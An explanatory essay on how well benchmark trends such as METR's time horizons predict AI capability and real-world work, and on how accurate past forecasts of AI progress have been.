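METR (2026) notes in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks helped at first, lowering the top of the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6 it was back above five times.

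Analysts' choices also matter more as a suite saturates. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. Because the correction mostly affects recent models, it changes the slope of the trend as well as its level, even though it is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

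The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the worry about saturation was exaggerated. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate. There was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%, and he thought reliability mattered most.

The online commenter is right that a 50% success rate is a low bar for most practical uses. But switching to 80% does not solve the measurement problem, because METR takes both horizons from the same fitted curve. METR (2026) explained in January that this curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and the bottom of a model's results independently. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only two minutes longer than GPT-5's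 when its 50% horizon was about twice as long. If so, the stagnation he noticed in the 80% figures was partly an artefact of how the curve is fitted.

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff graded them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, but they saw improvement, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Grades like these show the direction of progress but not a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. How well any of METR's tasks represent real work is a separate question.

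### How much depends on the human times?

METR treats the length of each task as a known number, although it often comes from timing a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much this matters. Including the uncertainty in task lengths widened the intervals for the time horizons by 14%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the task lengths were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

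The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying every task length by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without tilting it. An error by a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so it changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and by about eight if they double every seven.

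An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error: METR's stronger engineers may have tended to get the harder tasks. They would finish faster than ordinary engineers, making long tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models and the speed of progress.

Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that every doubling of human time increases a task's difficulty for an AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, a *spline*, and used item-response theory to estimate the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AIs. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore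 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their models predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures. The largest improvements were for AIs from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons fell in the flat region. Some of the new estimates were outside METR's original intervals.

This doesn't refute the overall trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each AI's general ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

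Extending the chart to longer tasks is riskier, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond about a day of human work. If difficulty again barely rises over some range, horizons will grow very fast for a while with little gain in ability. Cotra's argument about dividing up large projects implies something like this. If difficulty instead rises steeply, horizons could seem to stall while AI keeps improving as before. A forecaster who extends the straight line to 100 or 1,000 hours assumes that neither will happen.

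Time horizons also depend on the subject area. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a large collection of mathematical programming problems. The method ranked the models sensibly, and a different formula for how success declines with length gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the horizons varied with the type of task and with whose times served as the human baseline, so the paper treats them as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model. A trend in software horizons is a poor basis for predicting horizons in mathematics, even if both grow exponentially.

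### Forecasting benchmark scores

Forecasting an ordinary benchmark means predicting a percentage that cannot exceed 100. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this. Using 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, the study fitted each method to the older models and checked its predictions for newer ones.

Two of the methods predicted the score directly from a model's training compute or its release date, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted the model's general ability and then converted that into a benchmark score. One measure of general ability was the Elo rating, which comes from people's votes on which of two models gave a better answer. The other, PC-1, is a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. The typical errors for the best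 models of each period, in percentage points, were:

| Measure of general ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods started from a model's release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because the date reflects better training methods as well as more compute. But the date works only for frontier models, since many weaker models come out at the same time. When the researchers predicted scores for all the models, release date was the worst of the four predictors they tried and PC-1 was the best.

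An error of eight points is small enough to tell whether a benchmark is close to saturation, but not very impressive given how short the tests were. Some covered only two months, and there were few frontier models to test on. The results therefore provide little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts of that kind, using release dates and Elo ratings to predict scores for January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, in which AI agents fix real problems in software projects, they expected 54% from agents with a simple set of tools and 87% from the best agents. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they expected 55% and 66%, respectively.

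According to a participant in the online discussion of GPT-5, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified was about 75% by August 2025, up from about 64% in April. To reach the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast, the best agents needed to gain another 12 points in five months. That was slightly slower than their recent pace, so the forecast looked plausible then, although points become harder to gain near the top of an S-shaped curve. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast might be too low, because their method didn't account for reasoning models. *AI 2027* had expected 85% by the end of August, about ten points above the best score at the time.

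Pimpale and colleagues were much less certain about dates. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, they expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A small error in a curve's predicted slope can change when it reaches a given level by years. With the simple set of tools, they expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified in January 2028 instead.

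### A benchmark with no earlier trend

All these methods need past scores that are high enough to show a slope. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. People could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

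Nobody could have predicted this by extending the benchmark's own trend, because scores near zero fit both an S-shaped curve that is about to rise steeply and one that will stay flat for years. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising throughout, but forecasters could not convert that general progress into a score on this test without earlier scores well above zero.

A forecaster could still have looked at the record of other benchmarks. More than a year earlier, Karnofsky (2025) had observed in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that it was becoming difficult to create any benchmark that would last, because AI had matched people on many recent ones much sooner than expected. That was a good reason to think ARC-AGI-3 would not last long, but a forecaster could not have told from it whether models would need eight months or three years.

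The forecaster would also have had to specify the setup. A prediction in March that a model would score at least 90% by the end of November would have been right for the adapted setup but about 20 points too high for the same model on the standard setup.

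## Do benchmark trends predict what AI will do in real work?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first published METR's trend in task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They extended the trend five years ahead and concluded that AI would by then be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, provided that results on the test tasks carry over to real software work. According to the essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers overlooked this condition and took the study to show that AI able to replace most workers was less than five years away.

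A forecaster who uses rising benchmark scores to predict how AI will change a job has to assume that the test tasks resemble the work and that AI's ability at the work improves as fast as its scores. The forecaster also has to assume that employers will adopt the AI in a way that changes the job. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if scores rise exactly as predicted.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

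In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the benchmark trends with data on how AI agents perform in AI companies' own research. He found that agents at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, while the models' benchmark scores implied the same success rate on tasks of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long. At Google, the agents reached 80% on nine-minute tasks, and the benchmark scores implied roughly six hours, 41 times as long.

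A constant 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is about five doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmarks by only about 18 months. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. That would be a more serious problem, because forecasters couldn't correct the trend by adding a fixed delay.

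OpenAI first released such data in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), and extended them in November in a second post with the same main title. The November post gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without help. The table adds a rough estimate of the time horizons these figures imply, made by drawing METR's curve through the two bands:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
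|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's rates, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both come from the same four percentages, but they differ because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% estimates are less reliable because success rates in both bands are far below 80%. Naam's 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, so it matches the table partly by coincidence.

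Whether AI's progress in real work is keeping up with the benchmarks therefore depends on the success rate the user needs. A researcher who can check a result in a minute may find an agent useful even if it fails half the time. Someone who can't easily check the work needs a much higher success rate, and by that standard there was little progress.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that all measures of AI capability lack the equal steps of a scale like Celsius. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. In Lewis's example, an AI that made scientific breakthroughs even occasionally would transform science, and raising its success rate would matter less. For a driverless car, most of the value comes from the last fraction of a percent of reliability.

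### How the company data differ from METR's

Part of Naam's gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their systems well, this difference in expertise could explain as much as a factor of ten. A full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which is six or seven months of progress at METR's November rate.

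The scoring also differs. METR mostly uses programs that check the result. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, estimated the human time and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Its September figures also counted tasks in which a person had stepped in, as happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only unaided success, so a forecaster can't join the two sets into one trend.

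METR gives its tasks to every model, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. The agents' success rate can stay flat as they improve if researchers respond by giving them harder work, or rise without any new ability if researchers learn which tasks suit them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the mix of tasks may have changed, so that the figures do not measure capability alone.

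Benchmarks can also understate progress in real work. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the software that lets Anthropic's and OpenAI's models work on programming projects. METR did not test models in either.

Google's data cover only one period, so they show a level but not a rate of change. They are consistent with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components while people remain involved.

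So agents probably manage much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests, but the true gap may be far smaller than 33-fold. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because it comes from four months at one company and depends on the choice of an 80% success rate.

### Half the tasks is not half the job

The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, 35% of tasks that involved launching those runs, and 25% of tasks that involved code for running finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly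 finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

One weak step can hold back a whole job. If a project has ten steps and an agent has an independent 95% chance of completing each, it finishes the project 60% of the time. If its chance on one of those steps is only 25%, it finishes 16% of the time. Coey's *On Jaggedness* uses this kind of model, which economists call an O-ring model after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Coey also points out that employers can give the weak step to a person, or rearrange the work into sequences that AI does well throughout.

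This helps explain two claims from OpenAI that look inconsistent. In September it said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet even in October, its agents failed at most four-to-eight-hour tasks when they worked alone. The intern works under the direction of people, who still set the priorities and judge the results. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

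### Tidy tasks and fast feedback

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He starts from five differences METR itself had listed between its tasks and real ones. In the benchmark, programs score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins everything, and the environment usually stays the same unless the AI changes it.

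METR also scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. That figure is out of date, since it describes models from early 2025 and before. The rate of improvement matters more for forecasting, and METR found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks.

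However, even METR's messy tasks were fairly tidy. The tasks it rated from its two harder test sets averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The evidence that messiness doesn't slow the trend therefore doesn't cover the messier work that people most want to know about.

Witkin's second complaint is that models may have seen the answers. He traced 35 of the 46 task families from METR's largest test set. Eleven had solutions on the public internet, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Leaked answers would make progress look too fast only if newer models had gained more from them than older ones. That is possible, but Witkin's count cannot show whether it happened.

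Witkin also objects to METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR had 286 successful timings for 97 of these tasks, about three per task, mostly from engineers in its staff's professional network. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin says rewarded slow work, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. These are good reasons not to take a horizon of "five hours" literally, but weaker reasons to doubt the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the task lengths. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of METR's authors has defended the central findings against criticism of the method.

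Kwa and colleagues wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR still listed the relationship between its scores and real work among the things it aimed to understand better.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues partly tested this question by including tasks that call for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff did not find useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

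A plausible reason for this weakness is that benchmarks tend to test the abilities that developers find easiest to train. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer at once. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Most benchmarks also need answers that a program can check, so a forecaster who applies their trend to all work will probably overestimate how well AI will do tasks whose results are harder to check.

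Improvement may still spread from one kind of work to another. In early 2025, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described how uneven Claude 3.7 Sonnet's abilities were. The model could often complete a 50-minute coding task, but it failed at almost all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, many of which take a person a few minutes. Less than two years later, by November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

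### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to real work. It tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours. People compare each agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good.

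The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark launched. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Benchmark progress did carry over to the paid work in the index, but late and then very quickly. In October 2025, GPT-5 already had a time horizon of about three hours on METR's tasks, yet agents failed at nearly every freelance project, which looked like strong evidence that benchmark trends did not carry over. Thirteen months later, the best model matched the professional on two projects in five. As with ARC-AGI-3, the first scores did not indicate when the improvement would come.

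These results are compatible with Naam's 80% horizon of a few minutes. A model that does 41% of such projects well can complete many tasks that take hours, but the client can't know beforehand which ones.

The index leaves out much of what freelancers do. Its projects start with a brief and end with a set of files, but a freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds. A score of 100% would therefore not mean that AI had replaced freelancers.

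### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known forecast about AI and an occupation came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Nine years later radiologists were still in demand. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together within a few years, making radiologists more efficient and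 accurate.

He was right that AI would become much better at reading scans. But his 2016 advice was about people's careers, which depend on much more than the trend in image recognition. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and carry out some procedures. Even in reading scans, greater efficiency need not reduce the number of jobs. If AI halves the time each scan takes and hospitals respond by ordering twice as many, they need as many radiologists as before.

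Training a radiologist takes about a decade from the start of medical school, so a hospital system that followed the advice and stopped training them in 2016 would have been short of radiologists in the mid-2020s, whatever happened later.

### Are the economic effects late or missing?

The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (November 2026), describes the same dispute across the whole economy. People who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry and point to rising capability trends. In another essay, Hanania grants that those who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, which makes it more puzzling to him that he sees so little growth, job loss or change in daily life.

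The usual reply is that adoption takes time. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but American manufacturing did not get large productivity gains from them until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory accordingly, much as Coey expects employers to rearrange jobs around AI.

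The same fact can often support either answer. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life mostly went on as before after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test by conversing like a person. This could mean that the effects were still to come, or that the test had never been a good guide to economic effects.

OpenAI is a useful place to check whether slow adoption explains AI's missing effect elsewhere, because few organisations can have adopted AI agents more eagerly. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Yet the agents failed at most of the longer tasks when they worked alone. Slow adoption can't explain those failures, so at least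 part of the missing effect elsewhere is probably due to what AI can't yet do reliably.

On the other hand, the effects are hard to measure and may be larger than they look. METR has tried to compare how long developers take with and without AI. In its February 2026 progress report, METR said developers had kept some work out of the comparison because they expected AI to speed it up, which would make the benefit look too small. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much they get done.

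Small economic effects are strong evidence against predictions of large ones by 2026, but much weaker evidence against the capability trends, because extrapolating those trends gives no date for economic effects. People who attribute the small effects to a delay should still say how long they expect it to last, since otherwise continued low growth could never prove them wrong.

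## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published one of the first sets of AI forecasts precise enough to score. He commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, another of the four benchmarks, they expected 57.1%, and Chinchilla scored 67.5%.

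Their other two forecasts were much closer. They expected 73% on a test of recognising actions in videos, and the best model scored 75.3%. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, they expected 70.4%, slightly above the 66.6% achieved. Still, two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four only about one time in twenty. In a second round, after Minerva, the forecasts for June 2023 were closer.

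### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including many about AI. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, explains that participants worked in teams over four months and could win prizes for good reasoning as well as accuracy. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

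Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
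| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the 2.3% forecast therefore scores 0.95 and the 8.6% forecast scores 0.84. Both groups would have done far better by answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

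Better language models were behind all four results, so someone who misjudged that one development in 2022 would have got every question wrong in the same direction. This partly excuses the superforecasters, but it also means that forecasting many benchmarks at once protects against error less than it seems to.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the algorithm either. Many of the questions were easy to forecast by extending the trend, because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

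Although the forecasters underestimated AI progress, they overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. The domain experts expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain the forecasters' record.

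### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 a website called AI Digest invited its followers to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 people who took part were unusually bullish. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after OpenAI announced o3 | Median forecast | Result |
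|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On four of the benchmarks, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10 percentage points. Assuming no improvement on o3's scores would have given an average error of 30 points, so the forecasters clearly knew something about how far AI would get in a year. Both averages exclude RE-Bench, which has its own scale, on which 1 is the standard set by human experts.

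Participants did worst on Cybench. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suggests that some participants thought the tests looked hard and did not extend the trend. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. Participants predicted scores that were too high on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because companies tune their models for it. Some forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its seven tasks, which suggests that some participants had not looked up the scale.

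Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than the others did, but were no more accurate. Ajeya Cotra came third, though METR's measurements soon cast doubt on her forecast for 2026.

The same people did worse on yes-or-no questions. OpenAI publishes ratings of how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and the organisers asked whether each rating would rise during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

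Three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill with much confidence, but the miss on weapons has a clear explanation. Many participants argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, which seems to have been right. They got the forecast wrong because a model could also reach OpenAI's threshold in a less demanding way, by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and participants did not expect that.

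Revenue surprised the forecasters most. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate) was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Measured as a ratio, roughly half of the miss therefore came from the outdated starting figure, and the other half came from revenue growing almost fivefold instead of 3.4-fold.

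### The expert panel and Todd's forecasts

The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected slower progress than AI Digest's followers did, and AI soon overtook some of their forecasts. When they were asked about FrontierMath in 2025, the best score was 19%. Tetlock and Karger report that the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought that models would reach 90% by then. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

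Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the actual score still passed 32% a year early.

Experts also underestimated progress on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the experts answered, the top four models had each solved just one problem, and three different problems between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast amounted to two problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast for 2026 was bad, but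 it was too low by only three problems, which is a smaller error than "four years early" suggests.

Todd also scored other forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked about right in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

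Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well. *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than almost anyone else, also came fairly close. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and later at about 75%.

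This ranking deserves some caution because Todd covers a single period, in which progress was faster than the older trends implied. The most bullish forecasters come out on top in such a period whether or not they had good reasons. Some of Todd's own forecasts were informal remarks rather than explicit probabilities, though he reports the embarrassing ones. His median revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also prove too optimistic.

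### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasts of AI progress have been far less accurate for mathematics than for anything else. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Todd reports that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize until about 2054.

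In early September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 other problems. In November, a proof found with AI settled a second Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics.

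The researchers' answer was odd even in 2024. In the same survey, their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. It is hard to see why machines better than every living mathematician should need another twelve years to solve these problems, though the two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because no person had solved them either. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the median date was 2098. The researchers probably did not base all three dates on a single view of the future.

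Other groups did better, though not well:

- The 17 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a solution before 2030 at 26.5%, despite their question's strict conditions.
- The median expert on the panel said 20% by 2030, on an easier question. A quarter of the experts said at least 50%.
- Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

The panel's median forecast for 2040 was 60%. If the Navier–Stokes result counts, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.64 for the 2030 forecast and 0.16 for the 2040 forecast, so the experts were more accurate about whether AI would do this than about when.

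Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Company leaders had made broader claims. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. Such claims were right about mathematics, but they gave no particular reason to expect a breakthrough there before one in biology.

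Forecasters had reasons to expect rapid progress in mathematics, which suits reinforcement learning because programs can check so many of the answers. By the summer of 2025, models had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and were improving on FrontierMath. To predict that a model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a forecaster also had to assume that scores would keep rising quickly, and that a model able to solve hard problems with known answers could solve problems nobody had solved. Todd says he doubted both. The second doubt was reasonable, because no model had yet scored highly enough on FrontierMath to provide data on how scores related to original research.

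Even someone who accepted both assumptions would have had trouble predicting which problem the model would solve. Zvi notes in his October post on the results that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That OpenAI tried so many suggests it could not tell beforehand which ones those would be.

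Forecasters may have had more evidence about Navier–Stokes. RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* mentions that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published different but closely related results at almost the same time as OpenAI. When several groups get close at once, specialists can often tell that a problem is close to being solved. A specialist asked which Millennium Prize Problem would be solved first might well have picked this one, without being able to predict the year.

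In the same article, the mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted that most or all of the remaining five problems would be solved within five to ten years, but warned that he was very likely to be wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the five, was solved within months. This is compatible with his forecast, which was too broad to give much indication of what would happen next.

### Why the forecasts were too low

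Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. The first is that he had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads percentages linearly sees a gain of two points and expects another two. The logarithm of the score doesn't work as a scale near the top, because scores can't exceed 100%. A common alternative is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which METR also uses. Steady progress on this scale produces an S-shaped curve in percentages.

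A forecast of a benchmark score can depend heavily on whether the trend is extended in percentages or in log odds. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% around August 2025. Extending that trend in a straight line to the end of 2026 gives 53% if the line is drawn in percentages and 97% if it is drawn in log odds. The score had already reached 94% by September 2026, so the log-odds forecast was much closer.

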